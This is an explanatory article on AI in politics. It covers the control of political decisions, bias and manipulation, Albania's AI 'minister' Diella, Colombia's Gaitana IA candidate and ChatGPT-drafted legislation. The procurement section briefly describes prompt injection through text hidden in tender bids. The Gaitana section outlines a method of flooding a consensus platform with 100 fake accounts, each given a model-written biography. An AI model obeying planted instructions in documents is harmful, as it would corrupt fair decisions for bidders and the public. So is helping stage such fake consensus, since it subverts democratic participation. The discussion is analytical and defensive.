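# AI in politics: loss of human control, hidden bias and manipulation

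## How AI takes part in politics, and what it means for people to stay in control

Artificial intelligence (AI) takes part in politics as a writing tool, an adviser and, in a few places, the holder of a formal role. Voters ask chatbots about candidates, campaigns use chatbots to argue with voters, officials use them to draft rules, and Albania has given an AI system the title of minister. Other uses are older and less visible. AI already selects the news people read, moderates their online conversations and informs the decisions of courts and bureaucracies, as Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*.

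These uses have raised worries that people will lose control of political decisions and that AI will introduce bias or manipulation that few can detect.

### Language models and the people who configure them

Most of the recent cases involve large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that produce text in reply to instructions. A developer first trains the model to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is a poor assistant. Further training, called post-training, shapes how the model behaves and makes it a useful assistant. Typically, people or other models rate its answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Improvements in AI increasingly centre on post-training, according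 to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment. At this stage, the developer also decides whether a chatbot will recommend a party, decline to, or lay out several positions.

A company that offers a chatbot to the public adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users normally do not see. The prompt may set the chatbot's tone or permitted subjects, but it could also tell the chatbot to favour a candidate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model, the program that results from learning, from an AI system, which combines models with components such as interfaces and content filters. Two chatbots that run on the same model can give different answers about the same election because their system prompts differ, and a researcher who tests only the model will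 miss those instructions. A company can also rewrite a system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model.

### Six political roles

The roles that AI plays in politics differ in how much authority people hand over. The table runs from least to most.

| Role | What the AI system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting tool | Writes or edits a speech, letter or bill | Someone edits the text, signs it and answers for it |
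| Adviser | Answers questions from a voter or an official | The person weighs the answer and decides |
| Persuader | Argues for a view that its operator has chosen | The listener can disagree or leave |
| Petitioner | Addresses officials in citizens' names | Citizens may approve the message, or may not know of it; officials decide |
| Delegate | Votes or bargains for a person, using a prediction of that person's wishes | The person can set limits or override |
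| Officeholder | Carries a public office, or issues decisions with legal effect | Those who appointed the system can withdraw it |

An AI system's formal authority is a poor guide to its influence. Human officials may direct every step taken by software that holds the title of minister, while a drafting tool may determine the wording of a law because nobody read the draft closely. Psychologists and administrators call the second problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Giovanola (2026), in *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, counts it among the main risks for citizens who rely on AI to filter and summarise political information.

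In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher offers a finer measure of how much control people have handed over, using three terms from the debate about military drones. With a human "in the loop", the system acts only on a person's command. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it acts by itself and nobody can override it. In tax enforcement, for example, software might pick targets for audit only when an official asks, or it might sort through the data constantly and issue recommendations or summonses that officials then carry out. Danaher also warns that an official who is formally in the loop may be unable to second-guess a recommendation if the factors behind it are too complex for people to follow, a problem that applies to every row of the table.

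### Three links between citizens and decisions

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines "control" in the engineering sense, as monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed so that it behaves as desired. This definition doesn't specify whose desires count, so a company could have perfect control of its chatbot and use it to mislead voters. Human control over politics, by contrast, means people's ability to form their own political views, have them counted, and hold those who decide to account.

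Other writers divide the subject differently. *Human-AI Political Symbiosis* (Furlanis and Cerovac, 2025) starts from John Stuart Mill, who judged a democracy by whether it improves its citizens' capacities and by how well its procedures organise what those citizens contribute. Giovanola distinguishes four kinds of agency, including social agency, the capacity to meet others as equals and act together with them. The three links cover most of these ideas, and examining them is useful in practice because each can weaken while elections go on as before.

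The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh uses the term epistemic agency for people's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. In *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (2022), he argues that voting presupposes this control, because a ballot expresses beliefs, and citizens whose beliefs were planted by someone else express that person's beliefs instead. This can happen without force. In *AI and Epistemic Agency* (2025), he describes Claire, who grew up among racists and later learns that science doesn't support her belief in white superiority. She is free to drop the belief, but a propagandist may deliberately make that harder by targeting her. It may also become harder without anyone intending it, if her online circle contains only people who agree with her, or if her search results keep showing correlations between skin colour and success without explaining the causes.

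How often this happens is an empirical question. Coeckelbergh cites research suggesting that many internet users do meet opposing views, and he concludes only that such bubbles harm democracy in so far as they exist. A chatbot may even counteract them, since Claire could ask one for the best evidence against her belief. Furlanis and Cerovac build on that possibility and argue that citizens in a polluted information environment may need more help from AI, provided it strengthens their judgement and does not replace it.

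The second link, having views counted, covers more than ballots. Between elections, officials learn what people want from letters, consultations and public debate. Language models can produce any amount of such material with little effort, and Furlanis and Cerovac warn that this could make a fringe position look like a majority one. An organised campaign made to look like the spontaneous action of many citizens has long been called astroturfing. When it succeeds, votes are still counted correctly on election day, but between elections legislators respond to views that few citizens hold. Delegates weaken the link in another way, because a prediction of someone's vote can be counted in place of the vote itself.

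Danaher writes about the third link. He calls rule by algorithm "algocracy", a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He intends the word as neutral and does not use it to mean machines seizing power. His argument adapts one by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Epistocracy seems to follow if good outcomes make decisions legitimate and some people reach good outcomes more reliably than others. Estlund resists this conclusion because he holds that citizens are owed reasons they can understand. Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the experts. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both.

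The argument depends heavily on how much comprehension the first premise demands. Danaher thinks people must be able to scrutinise the factors a program uses to find likely tax evaders, not just be told that it does so, though they need not follow every line of its workings. He sees three obstacles: trade and government secrecy, learning methods whose results even programmers struggle to interpret, and algorithms built on top of other algorithms. He answers the objection that humans design every system by saying that designers, too, can lose their understanding of such systems, and that rule by programmers would be no more legitimate.

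Danaher's argument proves less than it may seem to, because few citizens could explain how a human ministry reaches its decisions either, though they do have someone to question and dismiss. Danaher himself grants that algorithms can catch more tax evaders than an understaffed agency would, and that well-built ones might avoid some of the prejudices of human officials. These gains have to be weighed against the loss of public understanding. Language models, which came into wide use after he wrote, will give a fluent explanation for any output on request, but nothing guarantees that it describes how the model produced the output. Voters can still remove a politician who relied on that output, but they may never learn the real reasons for the decision they are punishing.

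### Error, bias, persuasion and manipulation

Public argument about political AI often confuses four things, including error and bias. An error is a wrong answer, such as a false date for a registration deadline, and it can do damage even if nobody intended it. *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, another paper by Coeckelbergh, warns that text produced with no regard for truth creates a climate in which demagogues thrive. Bias is a consistent lean, and a political slant is bias in a model's answers towards one party, ideology or policy. Establishing a slant requires many answers and some standard of what an even-handed set would look like. Bias does not require intent either, since it can come from the training text or from the preferences of the people who rated answers.

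Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as changing someone's mind by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject, and complains that people often confuse it with manipulation. In a looser sense, the word covers every way of changing a mind, including threats. Experiments on persuasive chatbots measure how far opinions move, which does not by itself show whether the chatbot changed minds by giving such reasons or in some other way.

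The definition of manipulation is disputed. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence. A persuader openly appeals to a person's capacity to decide, and a coercer openly removes all acceptable options but one, so in both cases the target understands what is happening. A manipulator influences the decision without the target's awareness. In the paper's example, a person loves martinis but should not drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of this person are tempting, not manipulating, because the pressure is in plain view. If the friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that the drinker will see them, they are manipulating, even if every article is accurate and the drinker is better off. Manipulation therefore often involves falsehood but does not require it. A companion paper, *Technology, autonomy,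 and manipulation* (2019), adds that online manipulation works by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how people decide.

Influence can be open without a label explaining every psychological mechanism it uses. People who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can guess who put it there and roughly how it works. But if the alcohol industry had paid for the pictures to get smokers to switch to alcohol, Susser and colleagues would call the influence hidden, because it violates an assumption people reasonably rely on. They also require that someone intend to hide the influence.

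Klenk (2021) argues against this account in *(Online) manipulation*, because manipulation does not have to be hidden. A father who repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York is manipulating her, even if she sees what he is doing. A marketing expert can recognise targeted advertisements for baby products and still be influenced by them. Klenk's deeper objection is that, if manipulation must be hidden, an act no longer counts as manipulation once the target notices it. This shifts attention from the manipulator's conduct to the victim's alertness, and may lead governments to educate the public when they should restrain the manipulators.

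Klenk defines manipulation by carelessness instead of hiddenness. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons for doing so. Susser and colleagues had already addressed open cases like the father's, arguing that a person who knows about the pressure either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or gives in to bad reasons. Klenk's account also has the drawback of counting parents who steer small children without explaining as manipulators. He accepts this because he uses the word as a description and leaves the question of wrongness for later.

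Political chatbots are a good test of both accounts. A chatbot could make only true statements but argue for one side. If a party runs it under the party's name, users can discount what they read, as they would with a canvasser, so the chatbot isn't manipulative on the hidden-influence account. On the same account, it is manipulative if it says the same sentences but presents itself as neutral, with the one-sidedness written into its system prompt. Under Klenk's definition, the answer depends on how the operator chose the sentences. If the operator picked facts because they are reasons to vote for the candidate, the chatbot isn't manipulative even when its slant is concealed, which seems too lenient. If the operator has the software use whichever true remarks moved the most people in trials, relevant or not, the chatbot is manipulative even under the party's own name.

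Users who are told that they are talking to an AI may still not know that it has a goal, or who set it. On the hidden-influence account, the AI is then still manipulating them. If the operator also discloses the goal, the influence no longer counts as manipulation on that account, whereas on Klenk's account disclosure makes no difference. A law that requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI therefore does not fully address either concern.

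The last case is an assistant that lists the parties with a policy on rents and leaves one out. Under both accounts, it is wrong for an operator to order the omission to keep voters away from that party. If the assistant instead leaves out a small party because its training text contained little about it, nobody has manipulated the voter, but the voter has lost the same option. An omission that happens once is an error, and one that happens whenever the party is relevant is a bias. For the small party, bias is hardly a less serious charge than manipulation. It is also much easier to prove, because the answers are sufficient evidence, while proving manipulation requires showing what an operator intended or disregarded.

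A definition that leaves room for both accounts is influence that works by deceiving people or getting round their judgement, often without their noticing.

### Why detection is hard

Susser and colleagues regard manipulation as a "success concept", so an investigator must examine both the manipulator's intentions and the effect on the target to establish a case. They doubt that evidence of the effect will often be available, and they prefer the term "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate. Chatbots make manipulation even harder to establish.

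Conversations with chatbots are private, so each answer reaches one person, who often has no reason to doubt it. A poster or a television advertisement reaches supporters and opponents alike, and the opponents can reply. Even a forgery usually circulates in the open. Giovanola recounts that two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which a party leader seemed to discuss electoral fraud. It came during the legal silence period, which left almost no chance of rebuttal, but everyone could at least hear what they had to rebut.

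The effect on any one person is also likely to be small. If a chatbot raised a party's support among its users from 50 to 51 per cent, a poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three points, would miss the change. An experiment that randomly assigned people to use the chatbot or not would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of significance ((1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01²). Yet in an electorate of a million people who all used the chatbot, that one point would be worth 10,000 votes. Real effects may well be smaller than those in experiments, where researchers pay participants for their attention. Simon argues that in political influence, winning people's attention is harder than persuading them. A small effect is therefore some reason for calm, but it also means that a harmful one could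 go undetected.

The biggest problem for an investigator is that nobody sees what a chatbot would have told the same user under different conditions. A reader can compare two newspapers directly, but a chatbot's answer depends on the wording of the question, the earlier conversation, the system prompt, the model version and chance, so two neighbours learn little from a difference between their answers. Researchers partly get round this by sending a chatbot the same question many times and changing one detail, such as the name of the party. This can expose a consistent lean in its answers to invented users, but it can't show what the chatbot told real users last week, and the operator may have changed the prompt since. Operators that keep conversation logs and old versions of their prompts could make the comparison themselves, but those with something to hide are the least likely to publish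 the results.

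## An AI minister in Albania and an AI candidate in Colombia

In September 2025, Albania became the first country to give an AI system the title of cabinet minister. Six months later, an AI candidate called Gaitana IA appeared on ballot papers in Colombia. As far as public evidence shows, neither system has taken an official decision. People run both systems, and the practical questions are who those people are and whether anyone can check what they do.

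### How a chatbot became a minister

Diella, whose name means "sun", began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government portal where citizens request documents and other services. Anliker reports in the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that it gained a speaking avatar a few months later, a woman in traditional northern Albanian dress. The avatar has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. Bisha says in a court filing that she signed a contract in December 2024 allowing this use on the portal for one year, according to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026).

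On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Its task was to oversee public procurement, the state's buying of goods, works and services, by assessing each bid independently, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). The anti-corruption site anticor.world (2025) reported that Diella would decide the winners of all public tenders. Diella's legal status was more modest. Article 3 of President Bajram Begaj's decree appointing Rama as prime minister also made Rama directly responsible for Diella, the Tirana Times reported in *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

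Opposition members of parliament called the appointment unconstitutional. They banged on their desks when Rama presented the cabinet, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. The avatar addressed parliament from a large screen and said it was "hurt" by the criticism. A human minister answers for their own speech, but members had no way to question the person who wrote the avatar's words or the instructions that led a model to produce them.

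Bisha has sued the government for €1 million. She argues that she licensed her likeness for an assistant that answers technical questions and never agreed to become the face of a minister. The government says the claim has no basis.

### What Diella does today

Diella's everyday work is still on the portal. In *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, a *New York Times* report from January 2026, Jakes writes that Diella helps citizens apply for services online, replacing a system in which people paid bribes for documents and appointments. A month later, Shehu found that it was still a chatbot operating within set limits. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert she interviewed, knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker.

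Rama presented the larger plan on 17 November 2026, and Diella's avatar introduced it in a video message. 24 Orë covered the presentation in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, and the official text of Rama's speech is in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. A specialised body, the Centralised Purchasing Operator, will plan and run purchases for ministries, with advice from the United Nations' procurement office. Each business will have a virtual file that draws on more than 40 public registers, so bidders will no longer have to collect certificates from different offices.

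Diella is to oversee three stages of a tender: the technical specification, which sets out what the state wants to buy and what a bidder must be able to do; the price ceiling; and the examination and scoring of the bids. The government says that humans will still make the decisions. Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, "Gjoni", according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

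It is unclear how much people will still decide. The week before the speech, Rama had spoken of procurement carried out entirely through AI, according to the headline of 24 Orë's *Rama*. The two statements are compatible if software does all the preparation and an official approves the result. In Danaher's terms, that official would be in the loop, but an official given a finished ranking of six bids and an afternoon to sign it may add little to the decision. How much officials decide will depend largely on whether they must read the bids themselves and how often they reject what the system proposes.

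Official start dates for using AI in procurement also conflict. On 7 October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* quoted the economy and innovation minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, as saying it would begin "within the autumn". The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives her target as the autumn of next year. The later date is more plausible, because Rama said in November that Albania was only now ready to start building the new electronic system.

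This timetable casts doubt on some early praise. Jakes cites a December 2025 analysis in which experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited the AI minister with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. But a month after that analysis, Jakes wrote that Diella would "soon" be able to summarise bids, so any improvement by then is very unlikely to have come from Diella's judgement of tenders.

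### Who controls it

The National Agency for the Information Society, known by its Albanian initials AKSHI, built Diella with Microsoft and runs it. The software uses Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft cloud service that provides access to OpenAI's models. AKSHI reports directly to Prime Minister Rama, so Diella is under his authority. He has jokingly called Diella his daughter and said that "she is very loyal to her father".

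Several parties could therefore change how Diella behaves. The supplier can update or withdraw the underlying model. AKSHI can presumably rewrite the system prompt or alter the data the model receives, and Rama can give AKSHI orders. Anliker reports that the code is not public, and that outsiders do not know what data the system uses, who programs and supervises it, or what criteria it applies. So a losing bidder might never learn that the system's instructions had changed the week before.

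The decree settles who is politically responsible for Diella, but it doesn't identify the official who would sign a particular contract award, and there must be one if humans still make the decisions. Critics told Anliker's newspaper that nobody knew who would be legally responsible for an unlawful decision, and that politicians could blame corruption on the machine. A Facebook user quoted by the Tirana Times had already predicted that "the stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella."

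Companies that lose a tender in Albania can complain to the Public Procurement Commission and then go to court. To contest a ranking prepared by software, a company would need to see the scores, the reasons for them and, ideally, the instructions given to the software. It would also need to be free to complain, and the allegations against AKSHI matter most on this point.

### The investigation of AKSHI

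In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people in a case about AKSHI's tenders. The agency's director and her deputy were placed under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect that a criminal group used intimidation and violence to make competing companies withdraw their appeals, so that companies chosen in advance would win, according to the Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025).

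IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) describes alleged kickbacks that included cash hidden in wine boxes, drawing on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors also suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he dropped appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The tenders under suspicion did not cover Diella's development.

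The case was still open in the autumn of 2026. In April, authorities had seized property, accounts and other assets worth more than €40 million. Gazeta Lajm's *Nga zyrat e shtetit te prangat e SPAK* stresses that the seizure is provisional and that no court has established guilt. On 26 August, police arrested an alleged leader of the group who had been on the run for eight months. IntelliNews wrote that month that prosecutors had not yet indicted any of the accused. By late September, investigators were also examining suspected links to the police and the intelligence service, according to *Nga tenderët e AKSHI-t te komunikimet me SHISH-in* (2026). The former director reported to prosecutors on 12 October under a court order and remained under investigation, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

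The people who ran the agency responsible for Diella, an anti-corruption tool, are themselves suspected of corruption in tenders, though none of this is evidence that anyone tampered with Diella. Andi Hoxhaj, a specialist in Balkan law at King's College London, was more hopeful. He told Jakes that the government has not interfered with the investigation and that exposing corruption is better than concealing it. The check on the agency came from prosecutors who did not answer to the prime minister.

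### Whether a machine can take a bribe

Rama argues that Diella draws no salary, has no personal interests and has no cousins to favour. The argument has some merit, because bribes and threats work on officials who want money or are afraid, and software neither wants money nor feels fear. The e-Albania portal also shows that removing the clerk from a transaction can remove the opportunity for a bribe, although an ordinary online form might have done the same.

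A tender, however, can be corrupted at several points besides the scoring of bids. Suppose a ministry wants to buy servers, and a corrupt official writes into the specification a certificate that only one company holds. Even an incorruptible evaluator will then reject every other bidder. The favoured company could also arrange for a friendly firm to submit a worse offer, and the evaluator would correctly choose the better one. If an honest rival does bid and wants to appeal, someone can threaten its owner after the scoring.

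Prosecutors allege similar methods at AKSHI. They suspect that tender criteria favoured certain companies, that some businessmen took part as sham competitors, and that the group forced rivals to drop appeals. An AI system that scored bids impartially would not have prevented any of these practices.

Diella could be more useful at the earlier stages. Software with access to 40 registers might flag a requirement that only one company in the country can meet, two competing bidders that share an owner, or a price ceiling that looks too high. The Tirana Times has reported that companies that won AKSHI contracts had unusually high profits relative to revenue, which can be a sign that the state is paying too much. If the new system flagged such problems reliably and published the warnings, that would be a better argument for Diella than the fact that it has no relatives to favour.

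Rama's figures predate any such system. He said in November that contracts negotiated directly, without a prior notice, had fallen from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year. In 2025, 23 per cent of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, against 32.3 per cent in the European Union. If the figures are right, ordinary reforms achieved a good deal. The single-bidder figure is weak evidence of honest competition, though, because a sham bid is enough to give a tender a second bidder.

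Automation also moves the opportunity for corruption to people who can influence the system. A bribed official can distort only the tenders they handle, but someone who can edit Diella's instructions could distort every tender in the country by adding one sentence. Jakes suggests that a corrupt developer could program the system to ignore certain evidence. Bidders might also hide text in their documents that the model will follow as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. However, the few people who can edit the instructions are easier to monitor than thousands of procurement officials, provided the monitor is independent.

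### What an audit would need

The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but it has not fully explained how Diella will oversee tenders. Publishing the code would be of limited use without the model and its instructions, which largely determine which bids score higher.

An auditor would need a record of each tender that includes the bids, the exact version of the model, the system prompt, the output and the official's final decision. With these, the auditor could run the evaluation again, which is impossible with a human committee. If company A scored 82 and company B scored 74, the auditor could swap the two names, change nothing else and repeat the scoring 100 times. If the higher score followed A's name instead of its offer, the system would be favouring A.

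This is the strongest argument for letting software evaluate bids, but it depends on arrangements that Albania hasn't yet described. The supplier must keep the old model available, or the auditor can't repeat the test. Someone outside AKSHI must hold the records, because AKSHI reports to the prime minister, who is responsible for the system. Even a perfect record of the scoring wouldn't show that a company had withdrawn its appeal because of a threat.

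Jakes writes that nobody can measure how much Diella has reduced corruption, because its purpose is to prevent corruption, not detect it. That is true of the portal so far, but the government could measure the procurement system's effect by introducing it for a random half of comparable purchases and comparing the two halves on prices, the number of independent bidders and the rate of successful appeals.

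### Gaitana IA and its hundred approvals

The AI candidate Gaitana IA was on the ballot on 8 March 2026 for an Indigenous seat in Colombia's Senate and for a seat in the House of Representatives in the northern department of Sucre. It won fewer than 3,000 votes, under 2 per cent of the total for the Indigenous seat, according to *‘Gaitana IA’* (Acosta, 2026). If it had won, the seats would have gone to Carlos Redondo Rincón, a mechatronics engineer from the Senú community, and Luz Rincón, an Embera-Katío sociologist.

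Its co-founder, Natalia Aase, told Acosta that it was a consensus tool that community members aged 14 to 25 had developed. In the Senú community, men, women and young people sit around tables to discuss subjects such as fishing or women's health until they agree. The platform was meant to let people anywhere in Colombia do the same online. They could subscribe through a link, propose subjects and debate them, while the software organised what they wrote. Once a proposal had reached consensus, the two legislators would decide the direction of the resulting bill. This is far more modest than putting a machine in parliament, and it could give people a voice between elections.

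At least 100 people had to approve each decision, to guard against corruption. Aase argued that one person might be open to manipulation, but "you cannot manipulate a hundred if you don't even know who they are". This reasoning is sound for bribery and threats, because someone who wants to buy 100 votes has to find 100 voters. The secret ballot protects elections for the same reason.

The rule counts accounts, however, and the only condition for joining that Acosta mentions is a link. If nothing more is required, one operator can open 100 accounts in three hours and 20 minutes, at two minutes each. The operator can then have a language model write a different biography and comment for each account, so that moderators who search for copied text find nothing. If the operator proposes a looser limit on fishing off the coast and approves it from all 100 accounts, the proposal passes without the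 agreement of any real member, and the operator doesn't need to know who the other members are.

A majority rule would help, but not enough. If 300 real members vote, with 120 in favour of the proposal and 180 against, it fails. If the operator adds 100 fake accounts that vote in favour, it passes by 220 votes to 180. The accounts could also mislead the software that organises the debate, because 100 differently worded comments look like broad support.

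Even without fake accounts, a fixed threshold gets weaker as a platform grows. A threshold of 100 approvals is two thirds of a community of 150, but only 1 per cent of a platform with 10,000 subscribers, where almost any proposal can get that much support. A campaigner can send one misleading message to everybody and needs only 100 people to believe it, without having to identify them beforehand.

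Aase also cited the platform's use of a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. A blockchain can show that 100 accounts approved a proposal and that nobody later changed the tally, but not that the accounts belong to 100 people.

### What identity checks would change

Suppose the platform allowed one account per national identity card. The operator, who could otherwise carry out the attack in an afternoon, would then have to steal 100 cards or pay their owners. At 20 dollars a person, the attack would cost 2,000 dollars, and up to 100 people could talk about it. This would probably deter an attacker if the target were a minor local proposal, but it might not if the target were a mining law.

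A platform can make checks of this kind and still preserve the anonymity Aase relies on. One organisation checks the card and issues a random code that works once for each vote. A second organisation counts the codes and never sees the names. This protects members as long as the two organisations do not combine their records. It still excludes people who have no card or no suitable phone, and it may frighten away those for whom political activity is dangerous.

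Even weak checks catch clumsy fraud. In 2016, the petitions committee of Britain's House of Commons removed about 77,000 signatures from a petition for a second referendum on EU membership. Tens of thousands of them were listed as coming from Vatican City, which has fewer than 1,000 inhabitants. A more careful operator would have spread the signatures across plausible British postcodes.

The Senú tables need none of these measures, because neighbours recognise one another and one person can't pose as 100. A platform for a single community could keep some of that protection by having existing members vouch for new ones in person, but opening the debate to the whole country removes it.

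Identity checks would not stop the platform's administrators from creating accounts themselves or changing how the software groups and summarises opinions. They also would not settle how far legislators must follow the result. If Redondo and Rincón had been required to follow it, 100 fake accounts could have directed two members of Congress. Being free to ignore it would have let them stop a fraudulent proposal, but the rule would then have given little protection against a corrupt legislator.

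### Earlier AI candidates

Gaitana IA had several predecessors, each with people behind it. In Japan, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, in 2018 as an "AI mayor" who would let software analyse the city's policies. He came third with about 4,000 votes. In Denmark, an artists' collective founded the Synthetic Party in 2022, with a chatbot as its figurehead and a programme drawn from the texts of fringe parties. It failed to collect enough signatures to stand for parliament. In Britain, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in the 2024 general election as "AI Steve", promising to vote as local people instructed him through an AI system, and received 179 votes. The same year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make all his decisions. OpenAI, whose model the chatbot used, cut off its access for breaking a rule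 against political campaigning. Miller lost, but if he had won, an unelected company could have switched off the mayor's sole adviser.

### Laws against AI officeholders and AI persons

Most constitutions exclude AI from office without mentioning it. In Albania, a minister must be eligible to sit in parliament, which requires being an adult citizen whom no court has declared mentally incompetent. Diella is not a citizen. Article 3 of the decree appears to get around this by leaving the legal responsibility with Rama while Diella has the title. Similarly, only a qualified voter can run for mayor in Wyoming, so Miller stood rather than the AI.

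Some American states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI, meaning the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and natural features. In 2024, Utah banned government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. But personhood is separate from eligibility for office. A company is a legal person and can own land or sue, but it can't vote or become a minister. A state could therefore recognise AI systems as persons for some commercial purposes and still keep them out of government.

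The main argument for the bans is accountability. Courts can fine or imprison a minister, and voters can remove one, but these sanctions would have little effect on software. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argued in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that legal personhood for AI would let people use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability for their own actions. Numbers are also a problem, as the 100 accounts illustrate on a small scale. If AI citizens could vote or stand for office, a person who owned one could copy it, and whoever had the most computers would control the most votes and candidates.

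Opponents can reply that existing law already excludes AI from office, and that a sweeping ban may block useful arrangements. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that the robots could be liable for damage they caused. That might help victims if each robot had insurance or assets, although the law can also require the owner to insure it. Opponents can also object on moral grounds that if some future AI system could suffer, a law denying it any standing would have decided the matter before anyone had looked at the evidence. This is a reason to let legislators revisit a ban, but it has little bearing on who should run public procurement.

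The larger weakness of such bans for political control is that they regulate only titles. Albania could remove Diella's ministerial title and still build the same procurement system, with the same officials signing the same rankings. A law requiring a named official to give reasons for every award would apply whether or not Diella was a minister. It would slow purchasing, and a busy official could still ask a chatbot to write the reasons.

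## Laws and regulations drafted by AI

When a legislator or official asks a chatbot for a first draft, the people who vote on it or sign it can still change the text as freely as they could change a lobbyist's draft. But they will change it only if they notice something wrong, and they may see little reason to check a draft that reads well.

### A water-meter law in Porto Alegre

Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the southern Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, had received months of complaints from residents who had to pay for new water meters after thieves took the old ones. In June 2023, he used one sentence to ask ChatGPT for a bill to stop the city's water department from charging property owners for replacing stolen meters. ChatGPT produced eight articles and a written justification in about 15 seconds, according to The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT*, a reprinted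 *Washington Post* report.

The 36-member council approved the bill unanimously in October, and the mayor signed it on 23 November. Rosário revealed its origin six days later. He told Jeantet and Savarese that the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote" if he had done so earlier (*Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, 2023).

A file from the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, the city council, contains both the prompt and the draft. ChatGPT added several provisions that Rosário hadn't requested, including a 30-day deadline for replacing a stolen meter, a waiver of water charges if the department misses it, and an exception that lets the department charge owners whose negligence led to the theft. Rosário praised the deadline and the waiver as ideas he had never thought of, but the negligence exception narrows the protection he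 had asked for. All three provisions are in the text that the mayor signed, the Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar Nº 993* (2023).

The council's drafting staff made some changes to ChatGPT's text, although press accounts said that the council passed it unchanged. The staff fitted the bill into the existing water law and deleted an article that let the department issue supplementary rules. They also replaced "owner" with "user of the service", which seems to extend the protection to tenants. They noticed that the justification broke off mid-sentence. Rosário's office then sent a complete one, also written by ChatGPT, and the staff did not change its wording.

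That justification contained a questionable claim. In *Projeto de Lei Complementar*, Rosário (2023) told the council under his own name that the water department was responsible for the security of the meters. The council's legal opinion, *Parecer Prévio Nº 713/23* (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, 2023), notes that responsibility normally falls on the user, who has a duty to look after the equipment, and cites three court rulings. The opinion confirmed that the council could change this rule, but the justification presented the change as existing law. The opinion covered only legality and left the merits to the councillors, who did not know that a chatbot had written the justification.

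The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, first called the episode a "dangerous precedent" but changed his mind because he concluded that AI drafting would become a trend. Another councillor wanted the law revoked. The Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *LC 1002*, a later amendment to the same water law, does not list the meter article among the provisions it changes.

### Plans in the Emirates and Washington

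On 14 April 2025, the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to use AI to draft new laws and revise old ones. According to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), the plan is to connect federal and local laws with court judgments and public services in one database, track how laws affect people and the economy, and have AI suggest amendments. Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said this could speed up legislation by up to 70 per cent, as reported in Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*.

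law.co.il's *UAE To Be the World's First Country to Use AI to Recommend* (2025) noted that a month later it was still unclear which AI system the office would use or how it would work. Outsiders therefore could not tell who would write the prompts or check the results. They also had no enacted law to examine, whereas in Porto Alegre they did. Review matters more in the Emirates than in most countries because the Federal National Council, a consultative assembly, can debate bills but not block them. A feedback system that reports a law's effects could still be better than guesswork, provided someone outside the office can check what it measures.

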